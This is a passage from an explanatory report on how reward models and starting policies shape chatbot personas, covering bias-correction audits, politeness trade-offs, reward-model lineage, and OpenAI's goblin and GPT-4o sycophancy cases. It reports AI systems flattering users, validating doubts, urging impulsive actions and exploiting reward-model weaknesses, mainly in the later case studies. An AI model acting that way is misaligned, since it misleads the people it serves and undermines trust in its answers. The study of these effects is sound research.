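$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each value and a KL weight of 0.02. Setting $\lambda$ to 8 lowered the reward by 8 points for every 100 extra tokens, which is about the typical difference between a Skywork model's scores for a good and a bad reply.

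| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

Replies became shorter, as intended. The policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

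In the matched control runs, which had no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias moves the optimisation pressure onto another trait.

The Fein audit found that this reward model strongly penalised hedged answers, yet in the control runs, 600 steps of training against it did not raise the policy's stated confidence. The two results don't conflict outright, because stated confidence is not the same as hedging. But predicting a more confident policy from the audit alone would have been wrong here.

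The experiment also does not strictly remove a preference, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty themselves instead of estimating how much the reward model liked length. The same reward model already penalised padding in the Fein audit, so the penalty probably added a dislike of length where there was little liking to remove. Developers often use penalties of this kind, so the result matters in practice, but an edit sized to match the estimated preference might have had a smaller side effect.

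### Why pressure moves from one trait to another

Traits occur together in a policy's replies, so changing the reward for one changes how often the policy shows the others. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose half of the starting policy's replies are long. Of these, 80% are hedged, compared with 20% of the short ones. The reward model cares only about length. The exponential formula at $\beta=1$ then gives:

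| Reward for a long reply | Long replies after training | Hedged replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 36% |

Removing the preference for length takes hedging from 64% back to 50%, its level before training. A penalty that goes past neutral pushes hedging down to 36%, and the policy sounds more confident than it ever did. An audit with edited pairs would find no preference about hedging in any of the three cases. For weak pressure, the size of the side effect is approximately

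$$\beta\,a\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g_1,g_2)$$

where $a$ is the change in the reward for one trait, $g_1$ measures that trait and $g_2$ measures the other. Going from 0 to −1 in the example, this predicts a fall of 15 points in hedging, and the exact figure is 14.

The last row resembles the GRPO experiment, where confidence stayed at its starting level without the length penalty and rose when the penalty was added. Lamparth and colleagues give a similar explanation: penalising length discourages hedging, and a reward model that already scores confident replies higher does not counteract this.

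GRPO can add a second effect because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose length contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and everything else independently contributes 4, so the total standard deviation is 5. Removing the preference for length reduces the total to 4, so every remaining preference counts for 25% more. A trait unrelated to length could therefore grow after the edit.

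Neither mechanism necessarily explains the whole result. Shorter answers may leave less room to recall facts or add a caveat, regardless of what the reward model prefers. Training a policy with the length penalty and no reward model would test this. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preference for confident replies would not be needed to explain the change.

Even when two traits are correlated, training pressure on one may not affect the other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore be expected to encourage siding with the user, but it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment, which used different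 prompts and a different measure of sycophancy.

### The gap between test replies and the policy's replies

Many bias corrections estimate how much the score depends on a trait in one set of replies, then subtract that dependence. The corrected reward model almost automatically passes a bias test on the same replies, because the correction sets the measured dependence to zero. The trained policy writes different replies, in which traits may be correlated differently, so the correction may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimisation gap.

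They looked for it in published corrections. One method fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts the curve. This appeared to work on replies to everyday prompts, where it cut the average absolute overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04.

Best-of-N, however, compares replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models scored shorter replies higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five corrected models scored longer replies higher. The replies chosen by two of the five had a lower win rate on everyday prompts than before the correction, and for one model, accuracy on the maths problems dropped by 3.6 points. The earlier problem of pooling scores across prompts also affected this correction, which researchers had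 published as a solution.

The activation edit from Fein and colleagues did better in the same comparison, though it too lowered reply quality for one of the five reward models. Three researchers worked on both studies, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Identical audits, opposite outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained against the original reward model with one trained against the corrected version. They check whether true quality changed and whether any other irrelevant trait (one that does not itself affect quality) changed.

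| True quality | No other irrelevant trait moves | Another irrelevant trait moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their first theorem is that an audit on a fixed set of replies cannot always distinguish success from failure, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every test reply. The same reward model, with the same correction and audit results, can lead to success with one starting policy and failure with another.

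The proof constructs an example in which each reply is described by three numbers, called length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. The three numbers are uncorrelated in the test replies.

In the next example, four starting policies produce replies whose length, confidence and quality follow bell curves. The policies have the same average and spread for each quantity, but differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality. The covariance formula for side effects is exact for bell curves, so removing the length preference changes average confidence by $-\beta$ times its correlation with length, and likewise for quality.

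| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5β | +0.5β | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5β | −0.1β | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

A correction that stops length from earning reward improves policy A, because its long replies tend to be poor, but makes policy D worse, because its long replies tend to be good. The test replies, scores and correction are the same in all four cases, so any statistic an auditor could calculate from them is also the same.

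The word "substitution" can mislead here, because the definition counts any movement in another irrelevant trait, in either direction. In cases B and C confidence falls, which a developer might welcome. If the correlation between length and confidence had the opposite sign, confidence would rise instead and quality would be the same, so the theorem doesn't depend on which way confidence moves.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it does not establish how often an audit will mislead or by how much. The four policies are built to differ in exactly the correlations that matter, while real chatbots trained on similar text may be much more alike, so audits may still be informative in typical cases.

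The construction also depends on test replies that differ from the starting policy's. If an auditor samples replies from the starting policy and knows $\beta$, the reweighting method described earlier can estimate what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method works poorly for rare replies. It is therefore better for auditors to test the reward model on replies from the policy in question whenever possible.

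The second theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every other irrelevant trait in both trained policies. The proof is short because those same measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also covers DPO, since it requires only the two trained policies.

The measurements are difficult to make because nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of irrelevant traits. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a careful study can rule out substitution only among the traits it tracked. Their classification also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became much warmer with some users and colder with others.

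### Thirty published corrections and four checks

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success:

- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues tested the methods again.
- Twelve reported better quality in the policy's replies but did not measure the other traits needed to rule out substitution.
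- The other 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's quality at all.

None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. Many of the corrections may have worked well, but the published evidence can't distinguish them from corrections that moved the bias elsewhere.

The paper recommends four checks for future work:

1. **Test the policy's replies.** Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, and report how quality and traits change.
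2. **Measure traits the correction did not target.** The suggested minimum is length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. **Report the overall size of the scores before and after.** If a correction shrinks them all, training with the same KL penalty becomes weaker, and a trait may decline for that reason alone.
4. **Use at least two starting policies from different model families.** Researchers should also estimate the correction within each prompt, so that differences between prompts do not distort it.

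BiasReducer's GRPO experiment passes the first check. It uses two policies from different families but lacks the confidence figures, so it only partly passes the second.

Testing more traits makes false positives more likely, because the paper's default rule counts a trait as having moved if its change exceeds the margin of error, with no adjustment for the number of traits. At the usual 5% level, a study of ten independent traits would find at least one false movement about 40% of the time. The researchers chose this rule because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution.

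A study of persona would have to add to the suggested minimum of four checks. None of these experiments measured warmth or moral commentary, and BiasReducer's judge did not separate flattery from agreement. A length correction could make a policy curt with distressed users and still pass all four checks.

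## One reward model, different starting policies

A reward model can only reinforce replies that the starting policy already writes, so a trained policy's character comes from both. Under the exponential formula, their contributions add up when the trait's frequency is in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

As before, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that have the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among replies with and without it. The first term on the right depends only on the starting policy. The second is the reward model's effect, but it also depends on the starting policy, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages over that policy's replies.

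In an invented example, policy A starts out warm in 20% of its replies and policy B in 50%. One reward model scores warm replies 1 point higher than others, and another scores them 0.5 points lower. At $\beta=1$, the ideal policies are:

| Starting policy | Warm replies before training | After the first reward model | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| B | 50% | 73% | 38% |

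Swapping the reward models changes the log-odds of warmth by 1.5, and swapping the starting policies changes them by 1.4. At $\beta=3$, the reward-model effect would be 4.5 and the starting-policy effect would still be 1.4. Whether the reward model or the starting policy matters more therefore depends on how hard the developer trains and which models a study compares.

### Honesty and kindness about a cake

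In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model and tracked how chatbots balance informativeness against kindness. They borrowed their test from a psychology experiment on politeness. It has 13 stories, including ones about poems and presentations. In another, someone bakes a cake and asks a person who knows about baking how it tasted. The story gives the taster's real opinion, from one to five stars. The chatbot then chooses what the taster would say from eight options, such as "not good" and "not amazing".

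The psychologists' model of politeness starts with a speaker who wants to inform the listener and also to please them. The speaker chooses words $u$ about a cake that deserves $s$ stars with probability

$$P(u\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\big[\varphi\,\ln P(s\mid u)+(1-\varphi)\,\mathbb{E}(\text{stars}\mid u)\big]\Big)$$

$P(s\mid u)$ is the probability a literal-minded listener assigns to the true rating after hearing the words, and $\mathbb{E}(\text{stars}\mid u)$ is the rating that listener expects. The weight $\varphi$ ranges from 0, for a speaker who cares only about pleasing, to 1, for one who cares only about informing. A larger $\alpha$ makes the speaker choose the best option more consistently.

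Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" puts 80% on one star and 20% on two. "Not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely. "Amazing" suggests five stars with 90% probability, four with 9% and one with 1%. With only these three options and $\alpha=1$, the formula gives:

| Balance $\varphi$ | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
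| 0.5 | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 20% | 71% |

The full model adds a third motive, which is the speaker's concern with how they come across. Its speaker weighs the information in the words ($\omega_{\text{inf}}$), the pleasure they give ($\omega_{\text{soc}}$) and the impression they make ($\omega_{\text{pre}}$). In this version, $\varphi$ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. For example, someone who says "not amazing" about a dreadful cake seems both honest and considerate.

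Murthy and colleagues estimated these numbers from each chatbot's choices. They separately asked each chatbot whether each phrase fits each rating, so that an unusual understanding of "not amazing" wouldn't be mistaken for kindness.

$\varphi$ changed sensibly with instructions, falling sharply in all three model families when the researchers told commercial chatbots to make someone feel good. The weight on impressions rose, while the weights on information and on actually pleasing the listener were low. Murthy and colleagues propose this pattern as a signature of sycophancy. The model's fit is far from perfect, though, and its mean squared error on held-out choices was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters.

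### Eight training runs

For the training experiment, the team combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two algorithms, for eight configurations. One dataset, UltraFeedback, has AI-generated feedback that stresses following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has human choices that stress helpfulness and harmlessness.

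The researchers first trained each model for one pass to imitate the chosen replies in its dataset. They then trained it for one pass with DPO or PPO, using ArmoRM as the reward model in every PPO run. They repeated the politeness test at evenly spaced checkpoints during this second stage.

The largest shifts in all four parameters came within the first quarter of the second stage. If the same holds for other traits, a short training run could reveal the direction of a change. But the checkpoints don't capture changes during imitation. The learning rate may also have fallen after its peak, which would by itself make later changes smaller. An early plateau also doesn't rule out a later reversal, as in the invented flattery example.

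The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. With both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen put more weight on information and less on impressions than Llama did. As expected, UltraFeedback led to more weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF led to more weight on pleasing the listener, especially with DPO. These effects changed how each model developed, but the difference between the two models remained. Murthy and colleagues write only that the starting model "may" have an outsized effect.

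The paper shows these results mainly as curves and gives few exact values. The clearest ones are for $\varphi$, and they don't fit the general pattern. All four PPO runs ended at about 0.7. With DPO, Llama kept a more even balance, while Qwen reached almost 1 on both datasets, about 0.3 higher than with PPO. That 0.3 gap is larger than the 0.12 gap in the original experiment between people trying to be informative (0.49) and people trying to be kind (0.37).

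On this one parameter, the difference between Qwen and Llama nearly disappeared in the runs that shared a reward model. ArmoRM may have pulled both policies toward the same balance, or PPO may have done so regardless of the reward. Repeating the PPO runs with a second reward model would distinguish between these explanations, but the study used only one.

This also limits what we can conclude about reward models from the second finding. ArmoRM supplied the reward in every PPO run, and the dataset supplied only the prompts and the replies to imitate. Those runs therefore compare the influence of the starting model with that of prompts and example replies. In the DPO runs, the dataset supplied the preferences, but there was no separate reward model. ArmoRM was also trained on parts of both datasets, which the researchers suggest may have made PPO and DPO look more alike.

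Here too, the starting models differ in more than pretraining. Alibaba and Meta had already trained them to be chatbots, so they also differ in earlier rounds of feedback. Christian and colleagues had found that reward models similarly inherit traits from the models they are built on.

Finally, the chatbot answers with a single letter. In an ordinary conversation, a policy that picks "not amazing" might write a curt reply or a long, apologetic one. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to open-ended text, but smaller models struggled to produce phrases that covered the full range of opinions.

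### When the reward model has a different lineage

Research on reward-model benchmarks also shows how the starting policy changes a reward model's effect, though it measures quality rather than persona. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same policy, Ai2's Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The table gives five of the 17 runs. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

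| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped choices | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward models in the first two rows used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, and differed only in their base model. The Llama-based one scored higher on the benchmark and chose better replies in best-of-16. But with PPO it barely improved the policy, while the Tulu-based one added about six points. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the KL penalty. Both bases were trained from the same pretrained Llama model, so different chatbot training can create a mismatch even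 when the pretrained model is the same.

The fourth row shows a smaller loss from another kind of mismatch. That reward model was trained only on Skywork prompts, whereas PPO used Tulu prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own base model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

These results do not establish why lineage matters. Best-of-16 used replies from the same Tulu policy that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward model ranked those replies well. The problem may arise later, when PPO training produces replies that the reward model judges less reliably. The cause could also be the size of the score differences, which affects PPO but not best-of-N. In either case, an audit of how a reward model ranks the starting policy's replies could predict best-of-N results correctly and still be wrong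 about PPO.

Malik and colleagues also collected eight chatbots' replies to 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models tended to rank replies from their own base model, or its relatives, higher than other reward models did. This slight preference could affect persona, since a Llama-based reward model might pull a Tulu policy toward Llama's manner of writing, but the experiment did not test the style of trained policies.

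### Forecasting quality from benchmarks

Apart from these mismatches, reward models with moderate and high scores produced about equally good PPO policies, but very low scores somewhat predicted bad results. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues reported something similar in 2024.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues judged trained policies by human votes instead of benchmark tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine reward models selected its highest-scoring replies. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's selections. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

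The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did worst, with 1172. On the usual Arena scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. The original Llama model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models gave no measurable improvement over it.

These results do not show the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found with PPO. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model as the policy, scored 1176, while the one trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from another model family, scored 1204. In this setup, as in best-of-N, the reward model only had to choose among the starting policy's replies. Lineage may matter mostly in methods like PPO, where the reward model must keep scoring new replies as the policy changes.

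*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, of the measures tested, agreement with individual human choices best predicted a policy's Arena score. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The paper also reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. All of these correlations are imprecise because the study included only nine reward models.

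A high Arena score is weak evidence of persona, since people might like a brisk, precise policy as much as a warm, chatty one. The forecasts may also mix quality with style. On difficult prompts, the NaiveVerbosityModel baseline matched 59.8% of human choices, against 59.3% for Nemotron and 56.6% for Skywork's Gemma-based reward model. If the baseline picks the longer reply, as its name suggests, some of this accuracy is a preference for length. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, their correlations with the human-preference measures fell slightly.

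The reward model that produces the best policy can also depend on the starting policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* paired four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies, using ArmoRM's score as a stand-in for true quality, and found that no reward model was best for every policy. The least accurate of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the widest spread of scores for every starting policy. Policies trained against it gained more on its score than policies trained against the others gained on theirs, but their true quality did not rise to match.

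Another experiment in the same paper used a single Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The spread of a reward model's scores on that policy's replies had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in quality after one pass of training, while accuracy on the same replies had a correlation of −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores they had deliberately squeezed together. An auditor can measure the spread without any training.

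### Ten reward models and one starting policy

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), a study on predicting the results of training, has most of what is needed to compare personas. The researchers trained ten policies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using PPO and a different public reward model for each. The reward models came from different developers and included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Starling, one for mathematics and one for creative writing. About half of the training prompts were harmful requests.

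For each policy, the researchers measured how much training had changed the log-probability of a reply, $\ln\pi_k(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_0(y\mid x)$. They then fitted each policy's changes with a weighted sum of the other nine policies' changes, which explained a median of 88% of the variation. When they did the same with the rewards, the other nine reward models explained only 50%. The policies therefore had more in common than the reward models that trained them.

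Hamidieh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the overlap. Training may move a policy in certain directions whatever the reward, the starting policy may have only a few habits that are easy to amplify, or different reward models may favour some of the same behaviour. If either of the first two is right, a trait that appears in all ten policies would be better evidence about Qwen or PPO than about any one reward model. Some of the overlap may also come from differences in reply length, which could affect all ten policies in a similar way because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

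The researchers use this overlap to preview a policy without training it. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, the exponential formula gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Suppose training on one reward model multiplies the odds of a warm reply over a blunt one by four, and training on a second leaves them unchanged. Training on the average of the two rewards should multiply the odds by $4^{0.5}=2$. In a test on mathematics problems with a reward that combined correctness and length, the previews came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length.

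The method can also approximate rewards that aren't exact sums of old ones. A preview of training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, built from policies trained with five smaller Skywork reward models, was closer to the real result than a second training run was. A preview built from the nine other policies in the set of ten was less accurate, but still closer than any of the nine alone.

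Previews could let developers see a persona before paying for training. The researchers say previews would be most useful for effects the reward doesn't measure, but they have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects. They compared the ten policies by reward and by distance from one another, and did not measure traits. They also screened the policies first, and one reason for dropping a policy was that at least half of its replies shared a surface feature such as emoji. This screening is sensible for their purpose, but it could remove the policies with the most distinctive personas.

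### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained one starting policy against several open reward models and compared the warmth, hedging, flattery or moral commentary of the resulting policies. The studies by Malik, Frick and Hamidieh did the training but measured other things. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on four reward signals, one of them an open reward model, but measured the quality of the replies, as judged by a language model.

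The missing experiment could use six reward models and two starting policies, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. Audits would be used to choose reward models that differ clearly in their preferences for warmth and hedging but have similar accuracy. Each family should include reward models with strong and weak preferences for these traits, because otherwise an effect of lineage could look like an effect of the preference. Each pairing should be run three times, for a total of 36 runs, because results vary between runs. When Hamidieh and colleagues repeated GRPO training with a different random seed, the second run's gain in reward typically differed from the first by about 12%.

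The runs would differ only in reward model and starting policy, and the researchers would rescale the reward scores to a similar spread on the starting policy's replies. Comparing checkpoints at the same KL divergence, as well as at the same step, would help separate the direction of a change from its speed.

Control runs with random rewards would show what training does without a meaningful preference. Even these runs may change the policies, since Hamidieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which spurious rewards improved some models' mathematics. Other runs could use a reward model with its preference for warmth edited out.

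Before training, the researchers would record three predictions for each trait and pairing: one from edited pairs, one from the reward gap between the starting policy's own replies, and one from best-of-16. After training, people who didn't know which run each reply came from would rate the policies' replies to new prompts about subjects such as grief, code and moral dilemmas, rating praise separately from agreement. A language model could rate some of the replies, provided it wasn't one of the reward models and its ratings matched people's on a sample.

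For each trait, the analysis could split the log-odds after training, $\ell$, into parts:

$$\ell_{ijk}=\mu+s_i+m_j+(sm)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the effect of starting policy $i$, $m_j$ is the effect of reward model $j$, $(sm)_{ij}$ is any effect specific to that pairing, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the variation between repeated runs. If $m_j$ is large and matches the audit results, then one audit of a reward model gives useful information about every policy trained against it. If $(sm)_{ij}$ is large, auditors need to test each reward model on replies from the policy they care about.

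A partial version would need no new training. Anyone with access to the nine policies from the Arena experiment or the ten small Qwen policies could give them the same everyday prompts and compare their traits with audits of the reward models. This could show whether the reward models that score warm replies highest produced the warmest policies, but it could not estimate $s_i$ or $(sm)_{ij}$ because each set has only one starting policy.

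## Traced cases in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used small models and rewards that researchers chose. Companies that run popular chatbots have occasionally traced a trait through their own training, using reward signals that outsiders can't examine. The fullest public account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

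### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

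The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time, staff found that they were concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

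A playful system prompt could produce some of this on its own. To check whether training contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to audit the rewards. Among outputs that the policy had written during reinforcement learning, Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

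This audit measured the natural gap on the policy's own outputs, which helps predict the effect of training but can't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. If so, a repair that only deleted the word from the data would leave that preference in place.

The published figure of 76.2% also leaves out the size of the effect, since a dataset counts as positive whether the gap is 0.01 points or 5 points. The figure implies at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number gives that percentage. OpenAI did not publish the reward signal or say whether it came from a trained reward model or from a language model given instructions.

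OpenAI's account supplies two of the three findings that a full explanation needs. It reports that the reward preferred the trait and that mentions of the creatures increased during training, but it includes no matched run without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI later removed that reward signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data. It gave no figures for a model trained after these changes, and having made both, it could not have used such a model to isolate the effect of removing the reward. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that only took a system prompt out of use and left the trained model as it was. The Nerdy reward very probably caused some of the goblin mentions, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

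### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, for example, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%. The exponential formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change without the Nerdy prompt.

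OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to ordinary replies. However, the two rates would also rise together if some other part of the training favoured creatures under every prompt. The missing matched run would have distinguished these explanations.

The habit also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some of the reused outputs mentioned goblins, and a model trained on them became more likely to do the same. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

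GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the system prompt in Codex to suppress these mentions. A model can learn a habit from examples even if no current reward favours it, so an audit of GPT-5.5's rewards could easily miss the source of this one.

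The goblins led to a laboratory study of how far such habits spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on replies that all mentioned a goblin, using a single system prompt each time, then counted goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, goblins were 62 percentage points more common under it than under the others, so the habit mostly did not spread.

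The outcome differed when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The table gives averages over three persona prompts.

| Training on goblin replies | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

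Persona training added about 22 points elsewhere when it followed the general training, but almost nothing when it came first. If the same holds for ChatGPT, a few mentions of goblins in the ordinary training data could have made the effect of the Nerdy reward spread much further.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes this persona when the system prompt produces internal activations close to those the model has with no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, including sycophancy, habits tended to spread less when the activations were farther from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The study trained models by imitation on examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made goblins more likely. The study offers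 a plausible account of the spread in ChatGPT but does not test it directly.

The researchers also limited the habit's spread to other prompts by adding a KL penalty on changes to the model's replies with no system prompt. In a Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without lowering it under the training prompt.

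### The GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a more serious change in persona. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

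OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It describes training with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

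An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores sycophantic replies 1 point lower than others, and 20% of the starting policy's replies are sycophantic. The developer then moves a share $w$ of the weight to a new signal:

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{new}}$$

With $\beta=3$, the ideal policy is sycophantic in this share of its replies:

| Weight on the new signal | New signal is neutral about sycophancy | New signal scores sycophancy 1 point higher |
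|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 75% | 10.6% | 53% |

In the middle column, neither signal favours sycophancy, yet it becomes almost nine times as common as weight shifts between them. An audit of either signal alone would give the same result in every row. Predicting the policy requires the signals' weights, which OpenAI has not published. With GRPO, adding a signal can have this effect even if the old one keeps its weight, because of how GRPO rescales the scores.

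The evidence for this explanation is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, but gives no measurement of that preference. The increase in sycophancy was obvious to users, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process and published no figures. Restoring the previous model removed the problem, so the update as a whole was responsible. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and no published run separates the effects of those changes from that of the new reward. OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment.

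The checks before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal was built on, so they are poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to please its raters.

Memory may have contributed without any change in reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often chatbots agree with a user's claim when they should correct or qualify it. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. The researchers did not retrain the models, so an audit of a reward model could not have predicted the increase.

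### Three versions of Meta's assistant

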